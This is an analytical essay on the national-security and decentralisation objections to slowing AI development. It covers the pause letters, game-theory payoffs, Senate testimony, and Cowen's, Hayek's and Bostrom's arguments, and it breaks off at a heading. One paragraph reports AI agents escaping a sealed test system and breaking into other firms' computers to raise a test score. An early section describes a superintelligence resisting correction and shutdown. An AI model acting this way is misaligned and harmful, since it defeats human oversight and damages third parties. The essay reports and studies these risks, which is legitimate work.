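# The objection that AI-risk advocates ignore national security and a decentralised world

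## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

Some researchers, company founders and campaigners argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, and that governments and companies should therefore slow, halt or tightly limit its development. A common objection to these AI-risk advocates is that they reason as though the world had a single decision-maker. The world has nearly two hundred states, some of them armed rivals, and many of those states contain thousands of firms, laboratories and hobbyists who can write software without anyone's permission. The critics argue that a country that slows down cedes the technology to a rival that continues. They also argue that the power to make everyone slow down would itself be something to fear.

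The economist Tyler Cowen was making both halves of this objection in the spring of 2023. By September 2026, senior American politicians were repeating the half about rivals. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Qi (2026) relayed his remark from Reuters in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run *Global Times*.

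### The argument the critics are answering

Advocates word their argument in many ways and give very different odds of disaster, but most would accept something like this:

1. AI systems are improving fast, and several leading companies have said that they intend to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system dependably do what its makers want. Developers produce a model by training it on data. They can observe what it does, but they cannot read its aims off its code.
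3. A system much more capable than people, with aims that differ from theirs, would have a reason to resist correction (shutdown would defeat its aims) and might well have the means. The result would be loss of control: humans could no longer correct or stop it.
4. Commercial and national competition keeps any one developer from waiting until somebody solves this problem.
5. Developers should therefore hold back the most capable systems together, for long enough that methods of control can catch up.

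Much of the advocates' argument depends on the claim that nobody can yet guarantee how an AI system will behave. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a Google DeepMind safety researcher who said that engineers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will go on doing so when it matters. Some people reject the argument at this point, or think superintelligence is too distant to worry about, so they never reach the question of China. The national-security objection is aimed at a later step, where advocates move from competition to collective restraint. Both camps agree that competition stops anyone from slowing down alone. Advocates conclude that everyone must therefore slow down together, but critics take the same competition as a reason to think nobody will.

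### What the advocates have asked for

AI-risk advocates have made several requests, though critics sometimes talk about "the pause" as if there were only one. An objection that weakens one request may not apply to another.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with some 31,800 signatures, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. AI research in general and the use of existing products could continue. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*,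 Zvi estimated that at most four organisations could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 within the six months.

The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, addressed the question of other countries nine days later in three sentences of its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that the pause concerned only the largest training runs, that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. The last point depends on the size of the lead and would be harder to make now. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. The signatories also had not said how anyone would know when to end the pause. Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be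 Hurting Ourselves*, asked what kind of proof would let progress resume, and expected that politicians, once involved, might extend the delay indefinitely.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which TIME printed in full, contains no policy proposal, so security planners had nothing specific to oppose.

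On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama.

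Signatories disagree about what the superintelligence statement calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban, "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it as forbidding only projects that might plausibly produce superintelligence. He adds that its loudest opponents mostly think superintelligence is years away, so they should expect the prohibition to affect no one for years.

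A ban with no end date raises the question of how to enforce it. Zvi reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that without worldwide coordination somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that a worldwide body able to prevent this would be worse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This answers the complaint that the statement is vague fairly well, but it is a weaker reply to Ball, who was worried about what any working ban would have to look like. A country can also get most of the benefit of banning child labour whatever its neighbours do, which is not obviously true of banning superintelligence.

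Until July 2026 the dispute was mostly about hypothetical systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) had broken out of a sealed test system and got onto the internet. They then broke into the computers of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. On 4 August Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited break-ins by both OpenAI and Anthropic models as grounds for mandatory rules, in his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible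 AI Innovation* (2026). A month later the sponsors of three state AI laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). After the break-ins, legislators were arguing about rules and the companies about slowing down. The incidents are evidence that developers can fail to contain a system that pursues its task by means nobody authorised. They are much weaker evidence that a system could escape control for good, and they have no bearing on whether China would slow down too.

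"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. This time the appeal came from employees of leading AI companies rather than outside campaigners. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories on the day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed while existing AI stays in use. They did not ask anyone to start pacing, and they acknowledged in the letter that competition puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone.

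Ball signed this letter. He said that he did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so, and that an arrangement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This is consistent with his position in 2025, when he objected to a ban because nobody had worked out how to enforce it. In 2026 the signatories were asking for that work to begin. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, complained that the letter plays down the danger.

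The Next Web also collected hostile replies. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" asked the economist Christian Catalini. This is a good objection to the US slowing down alone, but the signatories had asked for an international mechanism. Against their proposal, it works only as a prediction that the mechanism will never exist. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said the bosses who signed could simply stop, and others suspected established companies of trying to shut out competitors.

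The requests have since diverged further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower gains in capability now, but he still rejects a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence.

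### Three claims in one objection

"You are ignoring national security" can mean that advocates do not discuss the rivalry between states, that their conclusion fails given that rivalry, or that their campaigning makes matters worse. A critic can be right about any one of these claims and wrong about the others.

Advocates' open letters give mixed evidence for the descriptive claim. The 2023 letter does not mention China or any contest between states; the race it describes is between laboratories. The preamble to the 2025 statement lists "national security risks" among the reasons for concern. It presents security as something superintelligence would threaten, and the statement does not address what a rival would do during a ban. In the 2026 letter, competition between countries is part of the reason for writing. Longer writings are a fairer test, because open letters are short and drafters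 cut whatever would lose them signatures.

The claim about substance doesn't depend on how much advocates write about China. 80,000 Hours quotes its simplest form, from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Whether that follows depends partly on how large the lead is, what it is good for, and whether Chinese laboratories would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. Many people assume they would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers get much of their speed by following close behind American ones.

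As for effect, Cowen argued in 2023 that a slowdown would politicise AI development, damage US national security and perhaps drive talent out of some of America's most innovative companies. Another version is that a pause would push the work to places it doesn't cover. A commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that this assumes international arms control is impossible. He has a point, because claims about effect often depend on a claim about substance that somebody still has to defend. But some don't. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner worried in 2023 that calling for a pause so early was crying wolf and would weaken later alarms, which is compatible with thinking a treaty both possible and desirable. Zvi had come to a similar view by 2025. He thought he had been wrong to welcome the 2023 letter, because opponents had used it for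 years to attack anyone who warned of the danger.

Each claim has a counterpart about decentralised societies. The counterparts are that advocates do not consider how such societies adapt to new technology, that any effective halt would need a central controller, and that campaigning for a halt helps to create such a controller.

### Ideas from international relations and game theory

Both camps take their terms from international relations and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

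*Anarchy* here means the lack of any authority above states that can make them keep their word, not chaos. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later, and no court or police force had the power to reverse it. A government considering an agreement on AI has to ask what it would do if the other side broke it.

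States have nobody to protect them, so they protect themselves. This produces the *security dilemma*, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. It can happen even if neither side wants a war. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build a missile defence around Moscow. It could not invade anyone with that system, but American planners saw their own deterrent weakening, and partly for that reason they developed missiles that carried several warheads each.

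States also care about *relative gains*, meaning how much they gain from a deal compared with a rival, since the rival may turn its share into power. During the Cold War, the Western allies restricted sales of advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union, even though both seller and buyer would have profited. In 1987 it emerged that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold such tools anyway, and American officials complained that the Soviet navy was using them to make quieter submarines. A pause in AI could likewise fail even if it would make both America and China safer, because China might object to being frozen in second place, or Washington might fear that China would use the time to catch up.

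In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Doping in professional cycling was an example. A rider gained an advantage by doping if his rivals were clean, and needed to dope to keep up if they were not, so even riders who would have preferred a clean sport doped. Axios applies the idea to AI, arguing that everyone might be safer if all slowed together, but any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat.

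An *assurance game*, or stag hunt, looks similar but works differently. The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, but can each catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, so nobody gains by leaving while the others stay, but doubt about whether the others will stay can ruin the hunt.

The difference depends on one number. The table shows payoffs to the United States, which are invented for illustration, and higher is better. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

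| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| US races, China slows | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| US slows, China races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher payoff whether China slows (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so trusting China to slow doesn't change the better choice. In the stag hunt, the best response to slowing is to slow. If Washington thinks Beijing will slow with probability *p*, the average payoff is 3*p* for slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections help in a stag hunt by raising *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to come with penalties heavy enough to change the payoffs. Cycling uses drug tests and suspensions for this purpose, and any AI treaty, such as the one MIRI has drafted, would need to achieve the same effect.

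Much therefore depends on what a country gets if it builds superintelligence alone. If it gets lasting dominance, a payoff of 4 is about right. If it gets a machine it cannot control, it gains little by racing alone. The institute gave this answer in 2023, and Tristan Harris, who signed the 2025 statement, has likewise said that neither side "wins" by building such a machine. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, every row of the table except the first is worth zero. A state then loses nothing by slowing, even when it expects its rival to race, and the dilemma disappears. A critic who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore assuming that the winner could control what it had built, and needs to argue for that assumption. The advocates also face a difficulty, because two governments may disagree about which game they are in. If Washington sees a stag hunt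 and Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, American reassurance will not make Beijing slow down.

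## The national-security case against slowing down

Washington has to choose a policy even when it cannot tell how Beijing sees the strategic situation. Governments have always faced such choices about armed rivals, and their defence planners have established ways of making them. Much of the resistance to a pause comes from these habits, which predate any forecast about AI.

### How a defence planner reasons

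Planners start from what a rival could do, because its intentions are hard to see and can change with a new leader. In a memorandum of January 1907, Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Britain did not need to decide whether Germany was seeking mastery of Europe or had no settled plan, since German mastery would be equally dangerous either way. The political scientist John Mearsheimer (2001) built a general theory on this idea in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, arguing that each state tries to be the strongest because it can never be certain of the others' intentions. In its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon adopted "capabilities-based" planning, in which planners ask how an adversary might fight rather than who it will be. Planners who apply this reasoning to AI give more weight to China's chips, engineers and data centres than to its statements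 about safety.

Planners also treat a lost lead as hard to recover, because military projects take so long. The Pentagon chose the design of its F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in July 2015. A country that waits for proof that a rival is ahead starts catching up years too late. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives a commercial example in a report on Chinese AI models. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it took years and billions of dollars. Dependence on a supplier differs from a lost military lead, but both are much easier to prevent than to reverse. A further fear with AI is that the leader pulls away for good, because it could use its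 better AI to build the next generation faster.

Planners give little weight to promises they cannot check. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and kept running a large secret weapons programme. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) explained why even sincere promises may fail. States have reasons to misrepresent their strength and resolve, and no state can bind itself not to use power it acquires later. A government might sincerely offer to share the benefits of superintelligence, but nothing would oblige it to do so once it had the technology.

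These habits turn doubt about China into a case for speed. In the stag hunt, slowing was the better choice if *p*, the probability that China slows, was above one half. That threshold assumed a payoff of 0 for slowing while China races. Someone who thinks a lost lead is nearly permanent would put this payoff much lower. If it is −9 and the other payoffs are unchanged, slowing is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A planner can therefore believe that Beijing would probably slow down too and still advise against slowing.

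### The Senate hearing on the pause letter

On 19 April 2023, four weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned three witnesses about military uses of AI. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the senior Republican, brought up the letter. He saw a greater risk in "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us", and he expected AI to determine all future competition between great powers. He asked whether anyone could expect competitors to pause too, and what would happen if America slowed down while they carried on (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, 2023).

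Jason Matheny answered first. He was president of the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the US government, and had served on the National Security Council. He thought it "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause. He had given part of the reason in his opening statement, where he said that AI lacks the usual signs that help intelligence analysts tell harmless uses of a technology from malicious ones. He was also unsure how the United States would use a pause, or whether democracies could use it to take the lead on norms for AI.

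Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days", apart from ceding the advantage to the adversary. He thought the character of the winning AI might matter even more than its power. China had already said that generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not help overthrow the state. He did not want models built to those rules to become the world's standard.

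Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the defence technology company Shift5, called a pause in AI development impracticable. He said that adversaries would continue, and that the United States would fall behind in cybersecurity and military applications and weaken the industry that kept it ahead. He said it would also give up its leadership on the ethics of using AI, because he did not think a country could set norms for a technology it had stopped developing.

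The hearing shows how security officials and contractors saw the letter, but it did not test their view. None of the three witnesses favoured a pause, and the two executives were urging the Pentagon to adopt the kind of technology their companies sold. Rounds had also described the letter as calling for "a pause in AI development", though its signatories wanted to stop only the training of systems beyond GPT-4. He then asked about loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, but the proposed pause would not have affected such weapons.

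None of the witnesses discussed loss of control in replying to Rounds. Senator Eric Schmitt later asked what kept them up at night. Matheny named new cyber weapons and bioweapons, Lospinoso named China's skill at collecting data, and Sankar wondered whether America had the will to adopt AI quickly enough.

Matheny thought a pause was nearly impossible, but in his testimony he still asked for strict controls. He wanted a licensing regime that covered large models and the computing power behind them, so that the government could stop companies from sharing the most capable models freely and could demand guarantees of security before release. Companies would have to report large computing clusters and training runs, and cloud providers would have to know who their customers were. He asked for strong export controls on leading-edge chips, with licences for harmless uses where the chips could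 be throttled remotely. He also wanted the Pentagon to invest in controls built into chips to prevent anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards.

These positions are consistent because the measures need different parties' consent. A worldwide pause requires China to agree and then keep its word without outside verification. Washington can license American laboratories under its own laws, and it had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 without asking Beijing. Matheny distrusted promises but was willing to restrain developers. He said he thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity, so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. On this view, a country that races can still lose its lead through careless security, so a planner could support a short halt at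 home without trusting China.

Schmitt told the witnesses that there was "not going to be a pause" and that the only choice was whether to lead.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Nineteen months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. All twelve commissioners backed the recommendation, and they described their consensus as bipartisan. It came first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that they considered most important. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. Five months before the report, Leopold Aschenbrenner had published his own case for a government-led project.

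The commissioners defined artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what this debate calls superintelligence. They proposed two specific measures, neither of which concerns safety. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give goods for the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which government orders suppliers must fill first.

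They argued that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where the first to arrive gains an advantage that latecomers cannot match. They put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. But they also saw China making rapid progress and developing AI for unmanned weapons, military decision-making and what they called cognitive warfare, so a planner would conclude that the United States could still lose its lead.

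Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in an interview with Axios (2025) that he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. In his view, the United States should therefore act decisively without waiting for such news.

This kind of reasoning has misled American officials before. In the late 1950s many of them believed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful and that America was well ahead. If officials follow Kuiken's rule and always assume that China may be further ahead than the intelligence suggests, they can never conclude from intelligence that it is safe to slow down.

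Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of such a system. He acknowledged that there were risks the country would have to confront, but he mainly answered that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. Most advocates of a pause would share that preference, but they doubt that either government would control the system, and Kuiken did not address this.

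He and Randall Schriver, who joined him in the interview, now lead the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its latest report, *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI production, from silicon wafers to trained models.

### The statements of September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been warning about China for months before Amodei asked for slower gains in capability on 12 September 2026. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported one such warning in June. Bessent went further on 8 September, telling an event held by the news site Breitbart, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI, and suggested that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country.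 The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* took him to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him on a pause: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

President Trump answered Amodei within a day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the warnings came from "negative forces" who were bringing up things that would not happen. The next day he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he allowed for some regulation, without giving details, and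 argued that winning would help with the risks. But in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he calls the alarm a hoax and says that robots will not take over the world.

House Speaker Mike Johnson was more moderate. He told CNN that a moratorium would let China "overlap us", and that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. He also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and preferred technology companies to take the lead on them. Johnson is about to lose the speakership because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect Hakeem Jeffries to succeed him in January. The argument will probably outlast the change of speaker, since Democrats have used it too. Joe Manchin, then a Democrat,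 opened the 2023 hearing he chaired by saying that America had to adopt key technologies faster than its potential adversaries.

David Sacks, who had said that every month counts, nevertheless told the leaders of AI companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He may have meant this mainly as a taunt, since he also accused them of worrying about lawsuits and of seeking rules that would hamper newer rivals. Taken literally, his advice is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If a few months decide the contest, a slowdown loses America that time whether the government orders it or the companies choose it.

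Bessent has combined his warnings with support for some cooperation. He told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" and that the administration had spent six months on a framework for both faster innovation and safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. In early October he criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation between the United States and China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). These remarks are compatible with refusing a unilateral pause, and they leave open what he would accept if China accepted it too.

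### The argument premise by premise

Officials rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from the hearing, the commission's report and the statements of 2026, it runs roughly like this:

1. If the United States slows down, China will continue. (Factual)
2. A lead in advanced AI gives the leading country lasting power over others. (Factual)
3. It would be very bad for China to hold that power. (Evaluative, though it depends on factual beliefs about what China's government would do)
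4. Slowing down would make AI only a little safer. (Factual, though how much safety counts as "a little" depends on what is at stake)
5. **Therefore:** the United States should not slow down.

The claim that China will continue counts against a joint slowdown only if it means that China would refuse to take part or would cheat undetected. If America slowed down alone, the claim need only be a forecast of what Chinese developers would do by themselves. Rounds asked about both cases, and Matheny mostly addressed the joint one. Bessent's "China won't pause" covers both, but he has also said that Chinese models "distill from the US models", meaning that their developers train them on the output of American models. That fits ChinaTalk's view that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress.

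Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" is the shortest version of the claim that leading in AI brings lasting power. The commissioners supported that claim by citing first-mover advantage. Lospinoso agreed with them about pausing but was less sure that a lead in models would last. He told the senators that keeping models secret only delays rivals, because the knowledge gets out eventually, and he saw America's durable advantage in its data. A lead of a few months matters a lot if its holder can use it to disable a rival's defences, but much less if the rival has the same system within months.

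One reason Schmitt gave to fear Chinese dominance is that AI strengthens a communist regime's control over information and is in many ways "built for" authoritarian rule. Sankar's worry about models with socialist characteristics is similar. These are partly predictions, and evidence about how China uses AI at home and abroad could support or weaken them. It is a separate question how bad a world dominated by China would be, and whether it would be worse than one in which humans had lost control of AI. A person can accept everything Schmitt said about surveillance and still rank the two outcomes differently from him.

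Critics give at least three reasons to think that delay would add little safety, and some of these apply only to certain kinds of delay. Trump thinks there is hardly any danger of a takeover. If he is right, a slowdown of any length would prevent little, but he has offered only assurances, without an argument that the danger is small. Sankar complained that six months would change nothing, which is a fair challenge to the 2023 letter but a much weaker one to a prohibition lasting until scientists agree that it is safe to proceed. Matheny did not see how the United States would use the time, an objection that a detailed research programme could meet. Advocates cannot simply ask for a longer halt, though, because that would also give a rival more time to catch up.

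Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on comparing two risks. Leaving other drawbacks aside, slowing down is the worse choice if the increase in the probability of lasting Chinese dominance, multiplied by how bad dominance would be, is greater than the reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe, multiplied by how bad catastrophe would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause raised the chance of dominance by 20 percentage points and lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2. The critics would then be right unless catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as dominance, which it may easily be if "catastrophe" means human extinction. Rounds said that pausing was the greater risk, but he gave no estimate for either side of this comparison.

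## The case from decentralised societies

That comparison left out the other drawbacks of slowing down. One is that somebody would need the power to make everyone else slow down, which would be true even if China did not exist. Many critics care about this at least as much as they care about China. They value a society in which no central authority decides what people may invent, and they doubt that AI justifies creating such an authority.

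### Cowen's essay

Cowen (2023) gave an early version of this view in a March blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that nearly all living Americans have known only a period when their country dominated much of the world and technology did not change radically. He thought AI was about to end that technological stability, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might soon end American dominance. On this view, a pause could not preserve the world as it was. He asked whether Americans, who faced upheaval anyway, would at least gain something from it.

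Cowen thought AI could bring large gains by making intelligence more freely available, helping with other threats to humanity and prolonging American dominance. He argued that waiting might mean facing a "more Chinese" version of the problem of making AI do what people want. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, because governments could not revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about where AI would lead. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* replied that engineers can foresee a meltdown without foreseeing everything nuclear power will do. Cowen concluded that Americans should go ahead, writing, "We designed/tolerated our decentralized society so we could take the plunge." He still supported research on AI safety and had funded some of it.

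The argument about stasis is weaker than it looks. Even if great change is coming, people can still affect how fast it comes and in what order, and a six-month pause on the largest training runs was never going to bring back the 1990s. The remark about decentralised society is more interesting, but Cowen doesn't explain it. At least four arguments could lie behind it:

1. Nobody holds the lever that a pause would need.
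2. Many people trying things out will find dangers that central planners miss.
3. Competing firms, states and AI systems keep one another in check.
4. The power needed to enforce a halt is itself dangerous.

A person can accept any of these claims without the others. Two of them are even in some tension, because if nobody can stop AI, nobody can have the oppressive power that stopping it would require.

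### Nobody holds the lever

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that an AI moratorium would either fail or involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. The group was responding to Anthropic, which had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Its reasons for expecting failure were that every government and every computer firm would have to comply, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that the governments keeping the agreement could not force a large government that defected back into it.

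A third possibility, which a critic might reasonably fear most, is that governments could build much of the surveillance and still fail to stop AI development, because it continues in secret or in countries outside the agreement.

The claim that no one can halt development is truer of AI as a whole than of the most advanced systems. Thousands of groups can build AI products, but Zvi estimated in 2023 that only a handful could train a frontier model. The US government has legal power over the American groups in that handful but not the foreign ones. How long a halt would last as the methods spread is a separate question.

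### Learning by trial and error

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy depends on knowledge scattered among millions of people, much of it about particular times and places, and no planning board could gather it all. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers start to use less of it without knowing the cause. Cowen appealed to this tradition when he wrote that our "inner Hayekian" should eventually pull us away from long arguments about doom.

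Applied to AI, the argument is that people discover a system's flaws by using it, in more situations than any regulator could list beforehand. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, holds a version of this view. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he credits the wide release of each new model with improving people's understanding of the risks. He worries more about AI that only laboratories and security agencies may use, because its failures are more likely to go unnoticed.

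Rules written in advance can also go out of date quickly. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives an example in *d/acc* (2025). SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very good model for a reported $6 million, and other developers were moving their spending from training models to running them. Buterin had not shared the common fear that the bill threatened open-source AI, but he came to think it was tied too closely to the technology of the day.

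But prices reflect a harm only if whoever causes it has to pay for it. Barak says this is why software is insecure, since a bug costs its developer nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Hayek accepted the general point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he used the example of factory smoke and said that something other than prices had to regulate it. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors.

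### Bostrom's black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or collected all the glass. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities.

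His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. To someone worried about weapons, Cowen's decentralised society looks a lot like this condition.

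Dispersal can fail because one attacker is enough, so the risk grows with the number of people who have access, even if the newcomers are as peaceful as everyone else. Suppose each person with access to such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If 100,000 people have access, the chance of a year without an attack is about 90 per cent. With a million people it is about 37 per cent, and with ten million it is below one in 20,000.

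Bostrom thinks that only extremely effective policing, strong global governance or both could protect the world against the full range of such inventions. As an illustration of such policing, he imagines everyone being made to wear cameras and microphones around the neck while software monitors them for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not say that anyone should build it. He regards his hypothesis as an open question and warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance.

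How far this supports a pause depends on whether AI can be built from things as easy to get as glass and batteries. Today, training a frontier model takes buildings full of specialised chips, so a government that wanted to halt it would have to monitor data centres rather than people's homes. However, Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. A halt now would therefore be much less intrusive than Bostrom's cameras, but it would last only if governments kept extending their control to cheaper machines.

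### The offence-defence balance

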